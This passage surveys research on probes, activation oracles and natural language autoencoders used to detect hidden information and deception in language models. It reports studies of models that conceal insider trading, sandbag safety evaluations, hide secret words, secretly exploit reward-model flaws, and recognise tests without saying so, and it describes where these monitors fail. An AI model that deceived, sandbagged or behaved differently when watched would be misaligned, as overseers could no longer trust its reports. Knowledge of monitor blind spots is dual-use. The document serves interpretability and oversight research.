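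In both BERT and wav2vec2, removing the grammatical properties raised the unexplained variance even when the regression included the word. This is evidence against the idea that grammar probes merely look up the current word. It does not settle the context-only hypothesis, because the regression included no information about neighbouring words. The "grammatical" properties also included word position and sentence length. An encoding probe can separate only the properties the researcher lists, and Shen and colleagues' version finds only linear relationships.

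### Probes for deception

Correlated properties have caused serious trouble for probes that are supposed to detect when a language model is deceiving someone. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained some of the best-known examples. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the main recipe:

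1. Take a simple statement of fact, for example about blue whales.
2. Insert it as the model's reply after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and again after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations at every token of the reply except the last five. This stops the probe from simply checking whether the finished statement is true.
4. Train a linear probe to tell which instruction the model received.
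5. To test a new reply, average the probe's scores over its tokens.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) notes that the probe learned from instructed deception but was tested on models that deceived spontaneously. In one test a model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one, was above 0.96. Guessing gives 0.5.

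Apollo's recipe did much worse when Natarajan and colleagues applied it to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. For sandbagging, it was only 0.518. Probes trained and tested on the same set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations for those nine sets therefore contained signals that separated deceptive from honest replies, but the recipe often missed them. Some of those signals may have been quirks of a particular set.

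In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. It answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

Apollo's probes also produce false positives. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested them on false statements that were not meant to deceive anyone. The model was being sarcastic, playing a game that allowed only wrong answers, speaking as a medieval peasant or reciting a deceptive line as an actor. The probes often classified these replies as deceptive.

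von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the properties that such probes were really tracking. They had models answer factual questions as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. Most earlier probes distinguished the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones, but the instructions alone gave the answer away. The researchers then placed both answers after the same instruction to play the character.

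They also built tests in which truth conflicted with another property. In one, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The probe scored "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In another, earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer more likely. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, where AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a true answer as more honest than a false one.

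| Probe | Different instructions | Same instruction | Truth against likelihood | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Apollo's main probe usually gave the obedient wrong answer a higher honesty score than the disobedient right one. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below 0.5 on this test, and the exception failed elsewhere. The probes' training examples had paired honesty with obedience, or with something close to it.

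The new probe is also linear, so the improvement came mainly from its training examples. These included questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, so telling the truth meant disobeying. Its perfect scores on the last two tests are unsurprising, since its designers had set out to remove those two cues. The 0.976 on the characters' answers is better evidence. Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe that works by asking the model whether it lied was nearly perfect on all the tests of this kind but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same instruction.

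The two groups also disagree about what a deception probe should detect. When a model plays a medieval peasant and states the peasant's false beliefs, Gupta and colleagues count this as honest role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues count the false beliefs of a model playing a medieval physician as lies, because they contradict what the model says by default. No probe can satisfy both definitions, so a designer has to choose whether to detect falsehood or an intention to mislead.

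Other recent probes transfer better to new kinds of falsehood. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested several of them on models that denied having a hidden goal, a kind of falsehood the probes had not been trained on. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, but 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics.

Even a high AUROC may not be enough for monitoring. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified information reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57 percent of the deceptive cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 19 percent when the threshold allowed 1 percent. The deceptive behaviour was from Google's Gemini, but the probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts. The probe could detect signs of deception in those transcripts, but not anything Gemini represented internally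 that was absent from them.

### A protocol for an image property

Suppose someone wants to know whether an image network's representation records that a photograph shows an indoor scene. A decoder might succeed by using brightness alone, because outdoor scenes are usually brighter. The lessons from language models suggest the following procedure.

1. Define the property. Decide how to classify car interiors, covered markets and views through a window. Have two people label each photograph independently, and set aside the ones on which they disagree.

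2. Split the photographs by place. All pictures of one building or street should go into the same part of the data, so that the decoder cannot recognise a familiar room and recall its label. Use one part for training, another for choosing the layer and the decoder, and a third for the final test.

3. Run the baselines. Find the score for always giving the most common answer. Then train the same kind of decoder on a few measurements of brightness and colour, and on representations from an untrained copy of the network. If brightness and colour do as well as the representation, the experiment has not shown that the representation records anything more about the setting. If the untrained copy does as well, the information is present, but there is no sign that training made it easier to read.

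4. Train decoders on control labels. Give each place a random label and test the decoder on new photographs of the same places, which shows how well it can memorise them. For a separate control, sort the photographs into narrow bands of brightness and shuffle the real labels within each band. This keeps the relationship between brightness and the label but destroys the rest. If the decoder does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, it is using more than brightness. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of shuffling to check that its probes detect more than a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning.

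5. Test photographs that break the usual pattern, such as sunlit conservatories and streets at night. Suppose 80 percent of bright photographs show outdoor scenes and 80 percent of dark ones show indoor scenes. A decoder that relies only on brightness will be right 80 percent of the time on ordinary photographs, 50 percent on equal numbers of all four combinations, and never on the exceptions alone. A decoder that reads the setting should do about equally well on all three. Repeat the test for other cues, using sofas on lawns and trees in shopping centres.

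6. If the decoder fails on the exceptions, add some of them to its training data and try again. The representation may record the setting even though the first decoder learned to use brightness instead. Keep at least one kind of exception, such as streets at night, out of the training data for the final test. Report the score for each kind separately, because a good average can hide one on which the decoder is almost always wrong.

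## Decoders that describe a representation in words

A probe answers only one question. Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models as decoders that take activations as input and produce text. One such decoder can answer many questions about an activation, or describe it without being given a question. Here, an activation is a token's whole hidden state at one layer.

A language model is a powerful decoder, but it can also guess well from anything it learned from its training text. That gives it more to guess from than the indoor-scene decoder, which could use brightness.

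### How an Activation Oracle works

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the task in 2024 under the name LatentQA. The decoder receives a model's activations and a question about them in ordinary English, and it answers in English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on a wider mix of tasks and called them oracles. An oracle starts as a copy of the target model, the one whose activations it will read. A query has four steps:

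1. Run the target model on some text and store the activations for one or more tokens.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each stored activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add the stored activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders.
4. Let the oracle continue as usual and write its answer.

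If *h*<sub>i</sub> is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and *v*<sub>i</sub> is the stored one, the third step replaces *h*<sub>i</sub> with

*h*<sub>i</sub>′ = *h*<sub>i</sub> + ‖*h*<sub>i</sub>‖ *v*<sub>i</sub>/‖*v*<sub>i</sub>‖.

This rescales the stored activation to the length of the oracle's own activation, so the oracle receives the stored activation's direction but not its original length. Pan and colleagues overwrote *h*<sub>i</sub> instead, but when Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting it, the activations grew far too large during training.

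The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about a conversation in which the assistant had an instruction to follow, such as to talk like a pirate.
- Yes-or-no questions made from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true.
- Text prediction, which made up about 60 percent of the examples. The oracle received the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens and had to write up to 20 tokens that came before or after them.

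Text prediction needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like. Training also takes little compute. An oracle for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, took 10 hours to train on a single high-end chip.

### Secret words and hidden training

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any such model. One test used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used activations.

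The secret word was in neither the prompt nor the reply. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) that without the activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words. It could then be right at most 5 percent of the time. The oracle was right more often than that, so at least some of its correct answers drew on the activations.

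The oracle's gains were smaller on other tests. When models followed an encoded instruction while concealing it, the oracle identified the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

To test the oracle on hidden fine-tuning, the researchers trained models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary conversation. They ran each altered model and its original on the same harmless prompt and gave the oracle the difference between their activations. An AI auditor then used the oracle's answers to work out what had changed. It scored 2 out of 5 on average, the same as with an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 meant the auditor had found the subject of the extra training, such as risky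 investments. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model, but there may have been little else to find, since most of these models behaved normally on other subjects.

### Answers from the prompt or the decoder's own knowledge

The answers to most questions are easier to guess than the secret words. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a benchmark that earlier work had used for these decoders. The decoder has to supply facts such as the currency of a country named in the target's prompt. A LatentQA decoder built from Llama 3.1 8B was right 64 percent of the time from activations, and so was the ordinary Llama model when given the prompt and no activations. For Ministral 8B, the ordinary model did better, with 68 percent against the decoder's 61.

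A decoder could therefore succeed by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the prompts from the activations, then gave the reconstructed prompts to ordinary Llama. Llama did at least as well as the decoder on four of the six kinds of fact and up to eight points worse on the other two.

Recovering the prompt is a success if the question is whether the representation contains it. But Nikolaou and colleagues have already proved that a language model's states determine the prompt, and an auditor usually has the prompt anyway. The auditor wants to know what the target model has added, such as an inference or a recalled fact. Li and colleagues call this privileged information, because it is available from the model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

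They tested for it by teaching the target facts about invented people and places that the decoder had never encountered. Given activations from prompts about these people, the decoder got none of the facts right. In another version, the facts went against what a person's name suggested, and the decoder's answers matched the stereotype better than what the target had learned. They also reversed the roles, teaching the facts only to the decoder. It then gave those facts 12 to 45 percent of the time when reading the target's activations. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so chance explains part of this, but probably not the higher figures.

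Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the test, whose prompt contained only an invented person's name. Their broader training raised average accuracy on three open models from about 5 to 14 percent, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, reached 35 percent. Oracles can therefore recover some knowledge that is in the target's weights but not in its prompt. It is unclear how much more they could have found. Linear probes reached only about 25 percent on a related dataset, and the targets answered open questions well but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

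### Why practitioners find oracles hard to use

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the released oracles on safety-related tasks. About half of the free-text answers were too vague to check. Many of the rest could have come from nearby text, which the text-prediction task trains an oracle to recover.

One of their experiments kept the text constant. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and one that lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They chose 54 neutral phrases that the target had written while working on both versions, and gave the oracle the activations for those phrases. In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions, and it never identified the missing fact. The activations for these short phrases may not have recorded that the fact was missing,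 but an auditor would have learned nothing from the oracle either way.

The oracles did better when given a list of options. An oracle correctly chose which of four reasons explained a change of direction in the target's reasoning 66 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a language model given only the same tokens, though the test had only 15 questions. The researchers remain optimistic and attribute the failures mainly to how current oracles are trained.

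### Confidence in an oracle's answers

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer even when they have little to go on. Torrielli and colleagues therefore looked for a way to tell the good answers from the bad, using 6,000 secret-word questions for each of four oracles. They compared several measures of confidence:

- The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100.
- The oracle answers 20 times with some randomness, and the confidence is the share of answers that agree.
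- The researchers list the 20 possible words and compare the probabilities that the oracle gives them. This is forced choice.

The last three columns give each measure's AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Oracle for | Correct, free text | Correct, forced choice | Written number | Agreement | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
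| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The confidence scores that the oracles wrote were not a useful guide to whether their answers were right. The Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6 oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Forced choice also raised accuracy, because in free text generic words such as "secret" and "password" compete with the right answer. An oracle's written answer can therefore leave out information that its probabilities reveal.

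An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal can't list the possible answers in advance. Agreement between repeated answers is the best of these measures in that case, though it is less reliable than forced choice and takes 20 times as much computation as a single answer.

### Descriptions without a question

A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can give a plausible reply whatever the activations contain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by using no questions. The method, developed at Anthropic, uses two language models that both start as copies of the target. The verbaliser turns one activation into a few short paragraphs, without access to the text that produced the activation.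 The reconstructor then estimates the activation from those paragraphs alone.

If *h* is the activation, *z* is the description and AR(*z*) is the reconstruction, training minimises the average error

L = E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖².

The researchers report the share of variance explained,

1 − L / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average.

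Two untrained copies would produce only nonsense, so training begins with examples. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the guesses. This typically brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty discourages descriptions that drift too far from readable text. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports 0.71 for the publicly released versions on fresh text.

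The activation, the description and the reconstruction form a chain like the one from picture to guess. Without any information about the activation, a reconstructor could do no better than guess the average activation, which scores 0. A score above 0 therefore proves that the description contains some information about the activation, but not that the description is true as a person would read it.

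The method can find things that nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

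### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that behaves well in a safety test because it recognises the test might behave differently in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also suspect one without writing it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives these figures for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Setting | Descriptions indicate awareness of a test |
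|---|---|
| Tests of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems | 26% |
| Real use of claude.ai | under 1% |

In the destructive-coding tests, the model never wrote that it suspected anything.

To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. An AI grader checked the descriptions for references to a test, and one description that contained any was enough to count the whole transcript as positive. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent.

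If false alarms were independent and affected 0.35 percent of tokens, checking 50 tokens per transcript would flag 16 percent of transcripts. But the same procedure flagged hardly any real conversations, so a uniform false-alarm rate can't explain the difference between tests and real use.

The descriptions also changed as expected in two experiments. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, signs of awareness became more or less common in the descriptions. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to sound more realistic, these signs became less common or did not change in frequency, though several of the differences were within noise.

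These results support comparisons between settings, but they do not show that on 26 percent of the problems the model believed it was in a test. The researchers say that the measure is not calibrated. A description that mentions the "swebench task format" counts as awareness, but a model can recognise a familiar kind of problem without concluding that someone is testing it. The verbaliser is a copy of the same model, so it could also recognise the format from clues in the activation and add the benchmark's name itself.

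The measure can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it stated its suspicion in more transcripts than were flagged through the descriptions. The descriptions did not mention the suspicion even next to the words that expressed it.

### The auditing game

Anthropic also tested whether the descriptions help an auditor find a hidden motive. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly listed 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit most of these flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it established that the target knew it was exploiting known flaws.

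Auditors without access to the target's training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 percent of the time without them, even when they had other tools for studying the network's internals. The autoencoders' descriptions mainly helped auditors connect a strange habit to its cause and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

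The result shows that the method can give an auditor useful evidence, but most audits still failed. When auditors could search the documents from the target's first stage of training, they often found the Oxford study almost at once, and the descriptions did not help any further.

The result is weaker evidence about what the activations contained. The verbaliser started as a copy of the altered target, so its weights already encoded information from the invented documents. A hint in the activations could have been enough for it to produce the idea from that information. This does not matter to an auditor who only wants to expose the motive, because the information came from the target. However, when the researchers trained another autoencoder on a later layer, its descriptions did not mention reward models, which suggests that the content of the activations mattered too.

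### False descriptions that reconstruct well

Many statements in the descriptions are wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites accuracy figures for claims about the text made by the system for Opus 4.6: 64 percent for general themes, 28 percent for names and other entities, and 24 percent for details. One description of a poem about a carrot quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the poem. These errors are easy to catch because the text is available, but nobody can check a claim about what the model was thinking that way.

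Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true. Anthropic advises reading for themes and confirming findings by independent methods. For example, the faulty training data confirmed the suspicion about Russian. *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* accepts the method as a way to generate hypotheses, but criticises Anthropic's video about it for not mentioning any limitations.

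A more basic objection is that the reward does not require the descriptions to be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports on two systems trained for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's ordinary guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 70 percent of the variance and the second 68 percent, although 99.3 percent of the second system's claims were false. Even in the first system, the share of true claims fell from 21 percent to 7.6 percent during reinforcement learning.

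False statements can work this well because the reconstructor needs only a consistent relationship between activations and descriptions. If descriptions of cookery texts always mention dogs, the reconstructor can learn that "dogs" means cookery. The false descriptions also usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A system trained to write only the paragraph about the last token explained 67 percent of the variance. But training does remove words that carry no information. When the experimenters added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting guess, the phrase disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

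Hu and Greenblatt (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought*. They had models answer competition mathematics problems without written working, and looked for traces of reasoning in the verbaliser's descriptions. On the easiest problems, 16 percent of the descriptions for Gemma 3 27B's correct answers resembled a chain of reasoning, compared with one of 78 for its wrong answers. They then asked another model to invent descriptions from the problem statements alone. The best of ten invented descriptions allowed as good a reconstruction as the real one. The apparent reasoning may therefore have been the verbaliser's guess at how someone would solve the problem.

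### More layers and a reward for accuracy

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) addressed several of these objections using Qwen3-8B. They first looked for information that the model could not report from the text itself. They asked about the age group of a blog's author, when a book was written, and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the original text. The text did contain the information, since the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could infer much more from it than Qwen could. But the descriptions contained conclusions that Qwen did not produce when asked directly, which answers part of Li and colleagues' objection.

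They then changed the autoencoder in three ways. The original verbaliser read only the activation from layer 24. The new one read the activations from layers 8 to 35 and a learned summary of the activations for earlier tokens. The reconstructor still had to rebuild only the activation from layer 24. Reading several layers helped because some information was easier to find in layers other than 24. For six secret words, the original system had revealed the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from layer 24, on which it was trained.

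The third change was a reward for accuracy. During a short final phase, Claude Opus 4.8 checked each description against the text and several likely continuations, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Claims about the text became much more accurate with little harm to other results, but the descriptions became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

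Applying the fact-checking reward throughout training worked badly, because the system made fewer false claims mainly by making vaguer ones. For a notice about a Korean language programme, the original system had invented a connection with Berkeley, while the system trained with constant fact-checking mentioned only an academic event involving Korean language or culture. The judge also gave no credit or penalty for claims it could not check, including those about the model's inner state, so greater accuracy about the text is only indirect evidence of accuracy about the model.

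Better reconstruction did not always make the descriptions more useful. Clues to a book's period and to methods of solving mathematics problems became more common early in training and then less common, while reconstruction kept improving. Another variant received activations for 12 consecutive tokens. The longest passages it copied from the text averaged 11 tokens, compared with 3 for the original. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text explained 64 percent of the variance, compared with about 80 percent for this variant. A decoder can therefore achieve much of a good score by repeating the text.

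None of the changes helped determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which matters to auditors. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of this kind by editing prompts and measuring whether the behaviour changes. Bazzani and Mossing report that, in those tests, several methods based on activations, including natural language autoencoders, predicted the changes in behaviour no better than a method that used only the transcript.

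The continuous monitoring that Drexler had in mind is also difficult because an autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This made invented facts easier to notice, because signs of the invention were present throughout the invented passage, but it made a secret word harder to find, because that signal was concentrated at the start of the reply.

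## What it shows when a decoder finds nothing

When a decoder finds nothing, either the information is absent or the decoder missed it. Under Drexler's rule, a representation that does not support image recognition likely contains no image information. But researchers observe only that the decoders they trained did no better than guessing, not that every possible decoder would fail. The more often their decoders would have succeeded if the information had been there, the more strongly this failure suggests that it is absent.

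A decoder's failure is evidence only about the information its task needs. If an encoder output only the average brightness of each picture, no decoder could name the objects well, but the representation would still contain information about the image. Information can be called absent only relative to some class of decoders, because in Shannon's sense a language model's hidden states contain almost everything in the prompt. For monitoring, the practical question is whether a decoder that someone might realistically build could extract the information.

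### How likely is a miss?

Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the information is present. The detection rate *d* is the probability that the decoder succeeds if the information is present. The false-alarm rate *a* is the probability that it appears to succeed if the information is absent. Bayes' rule then gives

P(present | failure) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

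P(present | success) = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*].

The table assumes even prior odds and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Detection rate | Chance of presence after a success | Chance of presence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 1% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% |
| 50% | 91% | 34% |
| 10% | 67% | 49% |

Lowering the detection rate from 90 to 50 percent hardly changes what we can conclude from a success, but it more than triples the chance that a decoder that finds nothing has missed information that is there. Researchers usually set the false-alarm rate by requiring a result that luck would produce only 5 percent of the time. They can't set the detection rate directly, because it depends on the decoder, the strength of the signal and the number of examples.

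*Excess Separability* (2026) simulates a probe that looks for signs that a language model has already seen a benchmark's questions. The analyst chooses a surface feature, which the method uses to allow for irrelevant differences between sets of questions. With a poor choice of feature, the detection rate fell from 82.5 to 45 percent. The false-alarm rate stayed at or below 5 percent, so an analyst who checked only for false alarms would not have noticed the drop. At even prior odds, when the probe finds nothing, the chance that the model has seen the questions anyway rises from about 16 to 37 percent.

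If "likely" means more than 50 percent, Drexler's claim is true at even prior odds for any decoder whose detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate. But a remaining chance of 34 or 49 percent is little reassurance. The claim can also fail at other prior odds. A component that plans delivery routes almost certainly records addresses. If we start 90 percent sure it does, and a decoder with a 90 percent detection rate finds nothing, there is still a 49 percent chance that the addresses are there.

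*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes standards of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves. It treats a negative result as showing only that an effect is "not established", which is a sensible default when nobody has measured the detection rate.

### A network that tracked the board in its own terms

A decoder can fail because it is too simple for the way the network arranges the information. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the small Othello network mentioned earlier on 20 million random but legal games. The network received only the sequence of moves and learned to predict legal next moves with an error rate of 0.01 percent. They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations.

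Li and colleagues' linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time in every layer of the network. On an untrained copy, the best linear probe was wrong 27 percent of the time, so training seemed to have made little difference. They inferred that if the network represented the board at all, the representation had no "simple linear form". When they added a hidden layer to the probes, the error fell to 1.7 percent at the network's best layer, compared with about 25 percent on the untrained copy.

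In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then made linear probes work on the same network by changing the labels. The table gives the accuracy they report at the best layer.

| Decoder | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common state of each square | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
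| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't convert that into colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports that linear probes reach 99.5 percent accuracy when discs are labelled this way instead of by colour, and that they succeed even on a single-layer network.

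The network chose legal moves so reliably that it was probably keeping track of the discs. That should have made anyone doubt that the failed probes showed the information was absent. Most monitoring offers no such clue, and nobody knows which categories the network uses. A flexible decoder is safer in that case because it can convert the network's categories into the monitor's.

### Features that take up little of the representation

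A network can also represent something accurately but faintly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had one output for an easy task, copying a particular entry, and another for a hard task, determining whether the sum of four other entries was odd. By the end of training, both outputs were right on every test example.

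The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports over 50 percent for the easy feature and about 5 percent for the hard one. The two features mattered equally to the network's task, so variance was a poor guide to importance.

This is partly because the network learns the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The network can also compute the hard feature in several ways, which can spread it over more directions in the representation. Features were also represented more weakly if they were rare in the training data or if a transformer had to output them later in a sequence. But in one set of experiments, image networks with connections that skip layers represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour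 was easier to learn.

A probe trained on the hard feature would have found it here, because the network's last layer reads it linearly without error. Methods that pick out the largest patterns are much more likely to miss it. Principal component analysis, for example, keeps only the directions in which the activations vary most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept two of these directions, the easy feature was still perfectly readable, but accuracy on the hard one was at chance until they kept at least four. An auditor who reduced the activations to two directions before training a decoder would have missed the hard feature.

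Comparing whole representations can mislead in the same way. A network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard one.

Lampinen and colleagues expect sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break activations into separate features, to have the same bias, because training rewards them for reconstructing as much of the variance as possible. Natural language autoencoders have a similar objective. One that explains 80 percent of the variance could in principle leave out four features that each explain as little variance as the hard one here.

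### An oracle that learned not to report

Activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations, can miss information because of how they were trained. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from the model under investigation can make the oracle worse at finding what that model conceals.

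Researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", without writing the word. They then trained one oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from the altered copies, using the same training questions for every oracle. These results are for copies trained only on the secret-word task.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
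|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The first oracle's success shows that the activations carried the word. The third oracle seems to have received this information too. A linear probe on its internal activations identified the word far more often than chance, although the probe may partly have recognised which altered copy the activations came from. Better evidence is that undoing training's changes to some of the oracle's layers restored the probability of the right word. Layers 18 to 23 had the largest effect, so the information was probably lost between the oracle's middle layers and its answer.

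The blind spot was specific to one word. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained some copies with the secret "leaf" and others with the secret "moon". Oracles trained on a "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on a "moon" copy did the reverse.

Nobody had trained the oracles to conceal anything. One plausible explanation is that an oracle learns to ignore a word's traces when they are in every training example, because they do not help it tell the examples apart. Bersia and Gaintseva did not identify the exact mechanism, and they tested only one base model and five words. The effect was also smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about the secret, and all the oracles did worse on those copies. But the failing oracles were often confident in a wrong word, so an auditor could not have relied on signs of uncertainty to detect the failure.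 It is safer to also use an oracle trained on the original model and compare the answers.

### Three explanations for silence

Natural language autoencoders describe activations without receiving a question, so an important fact can simply go unmentioned. Bazzani and Mossing consider three explanations, using how their test scores changed during training:

- The activations do not contain the information. Scores for detecting the influence of a misleading hint, and for inferring a blogger's age, stopped improving after the first 100 training steps. None of the changes to the method helped either. Claude Opus 4.8 also inferred age from the text much less accurately than it inferred a book's period or a writer's native language, so the text may hold few clues to age.
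- The activations contain the information, but training does not reward the autoencoder for mentioning it. Details more useful for reconstruction may have crowded out the clues to a book's period and to mathematical methods, which became rarer as training went on.
- Training rewards mentioning the information, but the autoencoder has not yet learned to do so. Secret words and artificially added concepts appeared in the descriptions more and more often for most of the training.

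Rising scores as the autoencoder trains are good evidence that earlier failures missed information that was there. The model under study stays frozen during this training, so an improvement can't come from new information in its activations. Flat scores are weaker evidence that the information is absent, because all the versions started from the same model and had similar objectives, so they could all miss the same information.

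### Planting information to measure detection

Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting information and checking whether the decoder finds it:

1. Take activations that do not contain the information, and add it at a known strength.
2. Repeat the entire procedure on them, including training the decoder and choosing the layer.
3. Count how often the procedure finds the planted information.
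4. Lower the strength until detection becomes unreliable. This is the detection floor.

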